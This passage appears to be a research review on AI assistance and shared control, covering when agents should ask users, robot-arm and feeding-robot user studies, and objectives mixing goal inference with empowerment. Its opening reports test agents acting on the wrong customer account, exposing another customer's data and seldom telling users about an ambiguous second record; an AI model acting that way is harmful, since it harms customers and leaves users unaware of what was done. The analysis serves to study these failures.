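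The first row is a different kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes one matching record from two, it acts equally often in both cases before it asks a question. This is like a missing candidate goal, because the agent has no reason to doubt the only record it can see. Making the agent more cautious doesn't solve the problem. Instructing agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut how often they acted, given a count of two matches, from 54% to 9%. But when the search returned only the first match, the instruction also made most agents act at least 20 percentage points less often when there was only one record, and every agent still acted at nearly the same rate with one record as with two.

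Making an action reversible didn't have quite the intended effect either. In a test with 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often once they had a tool to undo the action. That would be fine if they then told the user about the second record, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the cases.

### What asking costs

Asking the person to check takes their time, but so does finding a mistake late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first error they found and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. Checks mostly waste time when the agent is reliable, but when it isn't,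 each unchecked step adds to what the person may have to search through and the agent may have to redo. In one five-step example, the second step succeeds 70% of the time and the last three 85% to 90%. After the first step, the model schedules separate checks for steps 2 and 3, then no more until the end.

Forty-eight people tried this schedule on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with a simulated agent that made errors copied from real ones. They finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the scheduled checks. However, Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent can redo any faulty step. An irreversible step can't be redone, so a calculation based on time alone leaves out the main reason to ask, which is to prevent a permanent mistake.

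Asking the agent instead of the user whether to proceed takes none of the user's time. *SEAM* (2026) paused computer-using agents just before they submitted something and asked them whether to submit or stop. Agents then confirmed harmful actions 5 to 12 percentage points less often, while completion of harmless tasks fell by less than 3 points. Harmful confirmations fell most, by 17 to 27 points, when the evidence of harm was on the page in front of the agent. The question made almost no difference when the agent had read the evidence in an email several steps earlier.

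The best figures on task completion come from a customer-service test by Zhao and colleagues. They gave each customer a namesake with the same postcode and ran 13 earlier agents on 87 retail tasks. When the lookup tool returned the namesake first, agents changed the wrong account or charged its payment method in 26% of conversations, and completed 12% of tasks. When the tool returned both accounts, these errors fell to 4% and completion rose to 55%, but agents revealed the other customer's data in 30% of conversations.

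A third version of the tool withheld both accounts until the customer gave a street address that matched one of them. The extra question had essentially no effect on completion, which was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% when there was no namesake. There were no changes to the wrong account, but the design guarantees this as long as customers know their street and tell the truth.

The assistant has to ask a question whose answer will distinguish between the possibilities. In the same retail tasks, two of the newest models together changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two customers, and none followed an answer that did.

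## What people want from an assistant that shares control

Every question an assistant asks leaves a decision with the person. Some people may want to make those decisions because they like being in charge. Others may want to only because machines make mistakes, and would happily give up control to a machine that was good enough. Both groups would complain about a copilot that overrides them, so we can't tell from complaints whether someone values control for itself.

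A cleaner test would let people choose between steering themselves and having the assistant steer, with the same result either way, and measure how many extra seconds they would accept to keep steering. Only parts of the user studies of robot arms come close to this.

Surveys also tend to conflate having options (being able to bring about different outcomes), feeling in control, and achieving the goal. Someone who clicks on a cup and lets a robot arm fetch it could have picked any object on the table and gets the one they wanted, but may not feel that they did much. If they instead steer the arm by hand and knock the cup over, they have the same options and feel in control, but don't get the cup.

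### Timid and aggressive help

The eight students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study grasped objects with both timid and aggressive assistance. The timid version never took over completely, while the aggressive one did so as soon as the robot's confidence passed a threshold. The object was within comfortable reach in easy tasks and at the limit of the interface's reach in hard ones.

The researchers also controlled whether the robot guessed correctly. In half of the tasks they told it the goal. In the other half it used the nearest-object rule, so it pulled the wrong way until the person's input got closer to the right object.

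| Task | Robot's guess | Faster version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About equal | Opinions split |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive | Mostly aggressive |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Mostly timid |
| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Mostly timid |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong guess by the robot added 30.1 seconds. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but only because the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help is faster on average if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that with aggressive help, a wrong guess loses about five times as much time as a right guess saves (0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25).

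Participants mostly preferred the help that let them finish faster. The correlation between speed and preference was 0.66, so differences in time account for a little under half of the variation in preference. But on easy tasks where the robot was right, some participants preferred timid help even though it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control.

These participants may have valued control for itself, but they also had a practical reason to keep some, because they had used a robot that headed for the wrong object. They said they liked assistance when they could tell that the robot was doing the right thing. In the journal version of the study, Dragan and Srinivasa list making the robot's behaviour legible as one of the challenges for shared control.

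Other participants followed the robot's movement in the aggressive version without realising that they had lost control. The robot had guessed correctly what they wanted to do, so they felt in control and got the object.

In Javdani and colleagues' study, too, participants didn't clearly prefer the faster method. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with assistance that predicts a goal first. If they had cared only about reaching the object, they should have preferred hindsight optimisation, unless the difference in speed was too small to notice. One possible reason they didn't is that hindsight optimisation starts helping while the goal is still uncertain, so the arm departs from the person's commands earlier in the movement.

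### How much help lowers the sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome oneself the *sense of agency*. They measure it by asking people about it, or indirectly by having people estimate the delay between their action and its result. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the result, an effect called intentional binding.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) surveyed 24 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can. The assistant used policy blending, in which α set the robot's share of control over the arm's direction. It always had the correct goal and steered straight towards it, so wrong guesses about the goal can't explain the results. Participants still set the speed with the joystick, and the arm moved only while they were using it.

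Participants did five pairs of grasps without being told the value of α. After each pair they rated the second grasp on four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." All four ratings became less favourable as α rose from 0 to 1. Follow-up tests suggest that most of the change happens in the middle of the range, with little difference among very low values or among very high ones.

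Movements were less direct when people felt more in control. Across 120 grasps, the correlation between the average rating and the length of the arm's path was 0.52. Collier and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between agency and performance. But more help both straightens the arm's path and lowers the ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that, at a given level of help, people who feel more in control perform worse. The correlation is also less certain than it would be with 120 independent grasps, because each person contributed five. In some grasps with a lot of help, the path was nearly straight and the average rating was still above neutral.

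An assistant can't use a questionnaire to measure a person's sense of agency during a movement, so Collier and colleagues propose estimating it from the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm takes. They base this on a theory that people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they get, and feel less agency when the two don't match.

If the person pushes straight ahead and the robot's command is to go right at the same speed, the arm moves 18° away from the person's command at α = 0.25, 45° at 0.5 and 72° at 0.75. In this example the angle changes fastest in the middle of the range, where the ratings also seemed to change most. If both commands are straight ahead, the angle is zero at every α.

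Larger angles went with lower ratings. So help may reduce people's feeling of control only a little when they are already heading the right way, and most when they are making a mistake. This is a problem for designers, because help is most useful when people make mistakes, and an assistant that always kept the angle small would never correct them.

More help doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation increased it. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people credited themselves with the improvement even though they knew they had assistance.

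#### Letting people set the level

In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial they could turn at any time. Each grasped a water bottle four times and a golf ball on a tee four times, for 192 trials in total. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

| Average level of help during the trial | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 53.6% |
| About 1 | 20.3% |
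| 0 | 4.7% |

The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, so the large share of settings in the middle may only show that people left it alone. In two thirds of trials they didn't change it during the movement, and Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention. The settings at the two ends are more informative. People chose nearly full help about four times as often as none, although full help made them feel less in control. If feeling in control had mattered most to them, they would have turned the dial down.

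But people who received full help in this study still had some control, because they could slow or stop the arm by easing off the joystick. People may be willing to give up control over the direction of a movement if they can stop it.

The evidence on choosing settings is also mixed. Collier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people customised how much a robot helped them. They picked settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

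### People with spinal cord injuries

Researchers often cite one small study as evidence that disabled users prefer to steer for themselves (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, 2010 conference paper). Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm once a week for three weeks, in sessions of one to two hours. They had to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. Before the study, most of them could not grasp any of the objects without help.

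The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. The manual group controlled the gripper's position and tilt step by step. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it. At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire rating the device's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

| Group | Competence | Adaptability | Self-esteem | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
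| Manual | 2.18 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 2.19 |
| Automatic | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the manual group was more satisfied, but the difference of 0.19 points is too small to support much of a conclusion. If each group had five people, the standard error would be about 0.3. The automatic group also scored higher on self-esteem, which one would not expect if being helped were demoralising. Nobody stated a preference between the two modes on this questionnaire, because each person had used only one and the questions were about the device.

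In the automatic group, people whose tasks took more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9). In the manual group the correlation was only −0.3, which could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues infer that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than the machine's. When the automatic mode performed best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from automation but had enjoyed being in charge.

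The conference report describes the automatic mode as faster. The later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports comparable times by the end of the study, though the automatic mode still took significantly less effort. The manual group had improved a lot with practice, while the automatic group had mainly become more consistent, so a comparison made on the first day would have overstated the automatic mode's advantage.

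Both groups could fetch the same six objects, so the automatic mode removed control over the movement but not the choice of outcome. Dragan and Srinivasa assigned the goal in their study, as did Collier and colleagues. These studies compare ways of reaching a goal, while the dispute between empowerment and goal inference is about which goals remain reachable. Someone might gladly let an assistant control every movement of the arm but object if it decided what they would eat.

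One could test whether people value options they don't use by keeping a robot arm's movement the same and changing the options. The arm could feed someone a strawberry from a plate that also holds apple and melon, or from a plate that holds only the strawberry they would have picked anyway. If they liked the second meal less, they would be valuing the apple and melon even though they didn't eat them.

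### Being fed by a robot

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a robot arm feed ten people aged 28 to 57 with severe mobility impairments. The participants chose each piece of fruit. In the low-autonomy version, they also decided how the fork should pick up the piece, how it should approach their mouth and when. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions and left the other two to the person. Participants tried those versions with and without a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered after one try.

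Participants' ratings showed no statistically significant differences between the levels of autonomy. They rated the low-autonomy version as more effort than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier, but tended to say they would use the low-autonomy version anyway. Automating one of the three decisions per bite didn't seem to reduce the effort. This makes sense because a 30-bite meal would still take 60 decisions, compared with 90 in the low-autonomy version, not counting the choice of food.

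Collier and colleagues describe this study as showing that participants tended to prefer more effort and more control. The results do trend that way, but the study had only ten participants and found no significant difference. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings didn't differ significantly either. Participants didn't steer the arm in any version, so the study compares small differences in control near the automated end of the range.

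Participants differed a lot in what they wanted. One, with an injury at the very top of the spine, disliked the step-by-step questions. He wanted to give one command, control the speed himself, and have the robot decide everything else. Another valued being able to eat alone, without having to talk to anyone. An arm that did all the steering would still give him more independence, because the alternative was a caregiver.

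On average, participants said they would accept errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Both figures are well above the 16% at which aggressive help stopped saving time for Dragan and Srinivasa's students. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one is a stated tolerance and the other is calculated from task times, and dropping a piece of apple does little harm. These participants also had more to gain. One of them, who owned a robot arm without any automation, said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes, while an average trial with the feeding robot took a minute and a half.

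### Volunteers, fatigue and stakes

Able-bodied volunteers and people who depend on a robot's help probably value control differently. A volunteer who turns down the help loses a few seconds, while someone who can't eat without help may lose the meal or have to wait for another person. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, who may also experience agency differently, and more than half of their participants were between 18 and 24.

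Able-bodied people can still tell researchers whether a machine works. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Active robot-assisted feeding with a general-purpose mobile manipulator*, tested a feeding robot with ten able-bodied people and nine people with motor impairments, and both groups reported high success rates for what the robot did by itself. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) describes a pilot study designed to examine a separate question, whether people with and without impairments control a robot arm in the same way. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without used the arm for everyday tasks.

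Disabled users also differ from one another. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the questions about control and effort, and on the average of all the questions about autonomy. The researchers think that people who can do more for themselves expect more of a robot. But they found no significant difference in how much autonomy the two groups wanted, though with groups this small they could have missed a large one.

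Practice made the manual group in Kim's study faster, so a new user may underestimate how well they will eventually steer. Fatigue could shift preferences in either direction, and a tired user may want the opposite of what they wanted that morning. A half-minute grasp is too short to show these changes, and even Kim's participants spent at most six hours with the arm, spread over three weeks. Preferences can also depend on who else is present. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred to give the robot spoken commands when they ate alone, but to use a screen when they ate with someone else.

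The largest gap between these studies and everyday use is probably the stakes. A robot that drops a golf ball or a piece of fruit does no lasting harm, and an experimenter is usually close by to stop it. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted more confirmation from a software agent when its action seemed irreversible and other people could see it. A person whose robot arm is carrying hot soup might feel the same, although they might also trust the robot's hand more than their own.

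One of the feeding robot's users suggested varying the amount of help with the situation. He thought the automatic version was better for most things unless there was an error. If the robot failed to pick up a piece of food, he wanted it to ask him how to proceed.

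## Whether combined objectives remove the conflict

An assistant that only widens options may never let a task finish, and one that only follows its best guess may pursue the wrong goal, so it seems natural to reward both aims. Du and colleagues name this as future work, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. There are several ways to combine the aims, and they behave differently in three cases that caused problems for the pure objectives: the lander that hovers, the block that the assistant leaves on the person's goal, and the hall where seven useless switches score higher than four open rooms.

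### Adding the two rewards

Du and colleagues' copilot already had a combined objective, as one of their reviewers pointed out, because it was rewarded for both landing and empowerment. It helped people when the empowerment weight was small and hovered when the weight was large. Adding the two rewards therefore turned the conflict into a choice of how much weight to give empowerment.

A weight that suits one situation may not suit another. Suppose the assistant always earns 100 points when the person reaches their goal and c points per bit at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the lander example, c had to be below 0.2 for the copilot to land. In the hall, c also has to be small, because an assistant that keeps the switches working can keep earning the points per bit forever.

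The assistant will move a block out of the person's way only if c, the weight on the bonus for keeping options open, is large enough. Suppose a person on a big open grid wants the cell to their right, which has a block on it, but the assistant is sure they want a different cell. The person can reach 11 cells in two steps. Sliding the block up one cell would raise that to 12, a gain of 0.13 bits. If the assistant loses nothing by making the move, any positive c is enough. If it expects the move to delay the person by one step on the way to the supposed goal, it loses about 1 point, and c has to be above 0.08. With a horizon of ten steps, the same move raises the number of reachable cells only from 218 to 220, so c has to be about ten times as large.

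| What the assistant should do | Weight needed, horizon of 2 steps | Weight needed, horizon of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Land | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |
| Open the rooms | below 0.17 | below 0.03 |
| Move the block | above 0.08 | above 0.8 |

(The table gives the pilot 5 bits in the air at both horizons, and assumes that the person beside the block keeps waiting.)

With the short horizon, any weight between 0.08 and 0.17 gives the right result in all three cases, but with the long one, no weight does. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so one more option adds little when the person already has hundreds, even if it is the only one they want. A longer horizon removed the conflict in the five-cell corridor, but here it makes the bonus too weak to correct a wrong guess.

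### Switching when inference stalls

Du and colleagues suggest that an assistant could infer goals until the person gets stuck beside a block, then switch to empowerment. They didn't test this. In the trials they ran from the centre of the grid, goal inference with every cell as a candidate succeeded half the time, in 2.27 steps, while empowerment always succeeded, in 4.80 steps. A switching assistant would therefore beat pure empowerment on average if it finished the stalled trials within about 7 steps, including the time it takes to notice the stall. From the corner, where only a tenth of the trials stalled, the limit would be about 13 steps.

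Seven steps leave little time to distinguish a person who is stuck from one who has paused. The assistant also has to decide when to switch back to goal inference. If it does so as soon as it has moved the block, its beliefs will not have changed, and it may put the block back. It should either treat the waiting as evidence about the goal or leave the block alone until the person has moved.

In Lunar Lander, switching works as long as the pilot heads for a site on the list, because the copilot then has no reward for hovering. If the pilot heads for some other flat spot, the commands don't match any listed site. The copilot would take this as a stall, switch to widening the pilot's options, and hover. In the hall, the assistant would open the rooms while it was inferring goals. But if the person stopped to think and the assistant mistook that for a stall, it would block the rooms and turn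 the switches on.

In both cases, the problem is what the assistant switches to. Zurek and colleagues' robot arm returns control to the user when no listed goal fits. A copilot that did the same would leave the pilot free to land on the unlisted spot, but also at risk of crashing there. Returning control does not help the person beside the block, who already controls their own movements and needs the assistant to act.

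### Setting a floor under a person's power

A designer could forbid the assistant to reduce the person's options too far, instead of rewarding it for keeping them open. Heitzig and Potham mention two such rules for a robot that pursues some other aim, such as helping its current user in an assistance game. Under the first, the person's long-term power must not decrease over time. Under the second, it must not fall below its starting level.

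The difference affects what the assistant may do with the block. Suppose the rule applies to two-step empowerment, and the block starts directly in front of the person, whose goal is the cell to their right. The person can reach 11 cells. The assistant slides the block to the right, which raises the number to 12, and then slides it back towards the person's row and onto the goal, which lowers the number to 11 again. A rule against any decrease forbids the last move, but a rule that only protects the starting level allows it. Neither rule gives the assistant a reason to remove a block that was on the goal from the beginning, since leaving it there doesn't lower the number.

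For the lander, a floor on empowerment can be worse than a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, a large enough reward for landing can outweigh the bonus for empowerment. But if landing ends the game and leaves the pilot with 0 bits, any floor above zero forbids landing, however large the reward. In the hall, if the switches work at the start, the person has 9 bits. Opening the rooms would lower this to 3.70, so a floor on empowerment would also forbid opening them. A floor on individual power, with the four rooms as the list of goals, would allow it.

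Heitzig and Potham also warn that a rule like this may be impossible to satisfy. For example, the pilot of a lander with limited fuel can reach fewer places with every second of flight, whatever the copilot does. Every available action then breaks a rule against any decrease, so the copilot can't use the rule to choose among them.

### Rewarding the tasks that could come next

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, combine the aims for an agent that works alone. They wanted an agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it later. So the agent earns a reward for its current task and another for how well it could carry out an unknown second task, starting from wherever the current one leaves off:

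future reward = w × D × (average of γⁿ over all possible goals)

Here n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach a goal, w is the weight on future tasks, and γ is the discount factor. Every possible state counts equally as a goal. D is 1 if the current state ends the task and 1 − γ otherwise.

The factor D removes the advantage of prolonging a task. If the average is U, an agent that stays in one state forever collects w × (1 − γ) × U at each step, which adds up to wU. An agent that ends its task in an equally good state collects wU at once. Suppose a copilot had this reward, applied to the pilot's possible tasks, with U at 0.6 in the air and 0.5 after a safe landing, and with landing worth 100 points. Hovering would then be better only if w were above 1,000. Since U can't exceed 1, hovering forever would never be better than landing at once if w were below 100. The reward also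 differs between a safe landing and a crash, because a pilot can take off again only after a safe landing.

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest w that still lets the agent complete its task. They tested the method in small gridworlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner. Two harder grids have two or three boxes and the same number of coins to collect. In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person, and the agent should leave the dish alone. The table shows how often per episode the agent caused damage or, in the sushi grid, interfered.

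| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with a baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

(The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes.)

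The reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, because once the agent had lost that reward, it no longer discouraged further damage. A copilot with the same reward would have this problem at every landing.

#### Taking the sushi away

The agent with the plain future-task reward took the sushi off the belt because a dish that has been eaten can't be used in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues show that this incentive is very common. Suppose that by default the world moves from one state to another and can't go back. An agent that has no current task and could prevent the change would do so, unless future tasks are far more likely to need the new state than the old one (100 times as likely, with a discount factor of 0.99). Landing is a change of this kind, so a copilot has the same incentive to interfere with a pilot who decides to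 land, unless its reward for landing is large enough.

To fix this, they compare the agent with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. In environments without randomness, the agent gets credit for each future task only up to what the baseline would have achieved. Suppose doing nothing would leave a goal five steps away. The agent earns γ⁵ for that goal even if it could now get there in two steps, but only γ⁸ if its actions have left the goal eight steps away. They prove that the agent then gains nothing by interfering, and leave random environments to later work.

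For an assistant, this remedy goes too far. Doing nothing would mean passing the pilot's commands through unchanged, and using that as the baseline turns a reward for widening options into a penalty for taking them away. A copilot would then have no reason to stop a pilot who was about to land safely, which is desirable. But it would also earn no bonus for steadying a craft that was about to crash, because the baseline ends in a crash too. That steadying was the main benefit of the empowerment bonus in Du and colleagues' study.

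The penalty would help if the assistant itself had put the block on the person's goal. Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the start of the episode, so the assistant would keep losing reward until it undid the move. Some related methods compare each step with the one before it, so they would soon stop penalizing the misplaced block. But if the block was there from the start, the assistant would earn nothing for moving it.

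The list of future tasks also matters. The hall with switches has 640 states, since the person can be in 5 places (the hall or one of the four rooms) and the board has 128 settings. If each state is an equally likely goal, the future-task reward averages about 0.19 with working switches and 0.008 with open rooms, so it favors the switches, as empowerment does. Unlike empowerment, this average can't exceed 1. If reaching the right room is worth 100 points, the assistant opens the rooms in this hall for any w up to about 500. With w below 99, it would open them however many switches were added and however long the horizon was, whereas no positive weight on an empowerment bonus would guarantee that.

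Krakovna and colleagues don't use empowerment because it measures how many states an agent can reach but not which ones, so an agent could break a vase and make up for it by saving the sushi.

### Weighting goals by their probability

Individual power treats all goals on the list alike. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could instead weight each goal by the probability that the person has it, and update these probabilities as it watches the person. The sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals would then become a sum of p(g) × C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the person's capability for goal g and p(g) is the goal's probability. By changing how fast the assistant learns and forgets, a designer could make it anything from an assistant that only empowers the person to one that only helps with the most likely goal. Heitzig and Potham propose this in their conclusion but don't work it out.

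Suppose there are four possible goals. If the assistant keeps them all open, the person has a capability of 0.8 for each. If it commits to goal A, the capability is 1 for A and 0 for the others. When the goals count equally and the exponent is the recommended 2, keeping them open scores 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 and committing scores 1, so the assistant never commits, even when the person obviously wants A.

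With probability weights, keeping the goals open scores 0.64 and committing scores p(A), so the assistant now commits once A's probability is above 0.64. With an exponent of 1, the threshold would be 0.8, the point above which committing gives the person a better chance of success. The exponent of 2 therefore makes this assistant commit too early. If A has a probability of 0.7, the assistant commits and the person succeeds 70% of the time, although they would have succeeded 80% of the time with all the goals open.

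Probability weights solve the problem of the switches. If the assistant's list includes the board settings as well as the rooms, counting them all equally favours the switches by 64 to 5, since the person can produce 64 settings in three steps. If all 128 settings have a combined probability of 1% and the rooms share the rest, open rooms outweigh the switches by about 198 to 1, because only half of the settings, worth 0.5%, are within reach.

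The weights also make the result depend less on how the designer divides up the goal list. Heitzig and Potham point out that some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose the designer splits A into six versions, such as landing at site A facing left or facing right, and committing to A leaves all six available. If every version counts equally, committing scores 6 and keeping everything open scores 9 × 0.64 = 5.76, so the assistant commits, although nothing about the person has changed. With probability weights, the six versions share A's probability, so the split doesn't change the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises individual power can game the choice of goal list, and they don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself.

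#### When the probability is wrong

Weighting goals by their estimated probability brings back the weakness of goal inference, because the estimates can be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives A a probability of 0.9, but people in this situation want A only 30% of the time. The assistant commits to A, and they succeed 30% of the time. If it had counted the goals equally, it would have kept all four open, and they would have succeeded 80% of the time. If the person wants a fifth goal that isn't on the list, its weight is zero, so making that goal impossible doesn't lower the assistant's score.

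A designer can limit the damage by mixing some equal counting into the probabilities. If a share m of the total weight is split equally among the four goals, the assistant has to be surer before it commits:

| Share of weight split equally | Commits when A's probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Never |

The last row shows the assistant hovering again. At a share of a half, it keeps the other goals open even when it is certain that the person wants A. The share m is less sensitive to units than the empowerment weight c because m always lies between 0 and 1, but the designer still has to choose it.

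Combining the objectives does little for the person beside the block. Moving the block frees one cell but covers another, so if the assistant gives both cells the same small weight, it gains almost nothing from the move. It first has to infer from the person's waiting that they probably want the cell under the block, and ordinary goal inference would then move the block too.

### Whether each step earns points or costs them

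A copilot that earns a bonus at every step gains by making the flight longer. The long-term objective of Heitzig and Potham has the opposite sign, because every step costs something until the game ends. For one person, with most of the formula's parameters set to 1, it is

total cost now = 2^(−I) + γ × (expected total cost from the next state)

where I is the person's individual power in bits. The second term disappears when the current state is terminal. A step at 5 bits therefore costs 1/32 of a point, and a step at 0 bits costs 1.

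Suppose the pilot has 5 bits in the air, γ is 0.99, and landing earns no separate reward. The table compares hovering for ever with landing on the next step, with both counted from that step.

| Per-step term | After the landing | Hovering | Landing | The copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 point per bit | The game ends at 0 bits | 500 | 0 | Hovers |
| Cost | The game ends at 0 bits | −3.1 | −1 | Lands |
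| Cost | 0 bits for ever | −3.1 | −100 | Hovers |
| Cost | 4 bits for ever | −3.1 | −6.3 | Hovers |
| Cost | 6 bits for ever | −3.1 | −1.6 | Lands |

In the second row, changing the sign makes the copilot hurry instead of hover, which is dangerous because a crash also ends the game at 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham assume that every state belongs to at least one possible goal, so a person's power after a crash is zero, not lower. The total penalty, including the current step, is 1.02 points for crashing on the next step and 1.84 for a careful landing that takes 50 steps. A copilot with no other objective would therefore crash the craft as fast as it could.

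The copilot's haste also depends on how much power the pilot has. When the pilot has more than about 6.6 bits, hovering forever loses less than 1 point, so the copilot stays in the air despite the negative sign.

If the costs continue after the ending, there is no incentive to rush. In Heitzig and Potham's example with the pause and destroy buttons, the person goes on living without the robot and the costs continue. But then the copilot lands only if the pilot has as much power on the ground as in the air. What the model counts after touchdown matters more here than the sign of the per-step term.

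The paper's appendix has a softer version of the floor on power, but it is just as sensitive to how the end of the game is treated. An action is permissible if its expected future cost is no higher than the cost of keeping the present level of power for ever, which is 3.1 points here. The rule permits both landing and crashing if the game ends at touchdown, and forbids both if power is counted as 0 bits for ever afterwards.

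The copilot does better when the penalties continue and the goals are weighted by probability. Suppose the four goals in the example are landing sites. Keeping them all open gives a weighted sum of 0.64, so the penalty for each step is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56 points. Once the craft is at site A, that goal stays attained, and the penalty for each later step is 1 ÷ p(A). The copilot therefore lands at A when p(A) is above 0.64, without any separate reward for landing. If the probability that the pilot wants to crash is only 0.001, the penalty for a wreck is 1,000 points a step. The copilot can't score well by hovering and refusing to land either, because the pilot's capability for every site would then be zero.

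In this example, one objective avoids both hovering and landing too early, provided that the probabilities are good and the model continues past touchdown. If the model ended at touchdown, landing at a site with a probability of only 5% would incur a one-time penalty of 20 points, compared with 156 for keeping all four sites open for ever, so the copilot would again land too early.

### The missing experiment

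A good test of a combined objective would compare it with both pure objectives on the same task. Du and colleagues report two comparisons that each lack one of these conditions. Their gridworld compares goal inference with empowerment but doesn't include a mixture of the two. Their study with people compares a copilot rewarded for landing with one rewarded for both landing and empowerment, but doesn't include one rewarded for empowerment alone. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent's task reward with a combined objective, but their agent has no person to assist.

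No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed this gap. Ellis and colleagues trained a code assistant to maximise empowerment without trying to infer the programmer's goal. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained some gridworld assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach a goal, but apparently none to do both. How often a bystander lost empowerment varied a lot with the assistant's objective, even in identical layouts, so their test suite would be convenient for testing a combined objective.

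Goal inference has been improving without a bonus for options. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people steered a robot with several kinds of assistance. The paper's new method infers goals with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that fit what the person does. Eleven participants liked it best, and the twelfth preferred to steer without help. Participants complained that one of the other methods often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting with wrong predictions. A bonus for options is supposed to reduce these faults, and here better inference seems to have reduced them.

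A combined objective would have to outperform a method like that, and an easy task wouldn't show whether it could. When the list of goals is complete and mistakes are easy to undo, goal inference does well alone and a bonus for keeping options open adds little. The test needs a task where reaching one goal makes the others unreachable, as landing does, and a list of goals that sometimes omits what the person wants.
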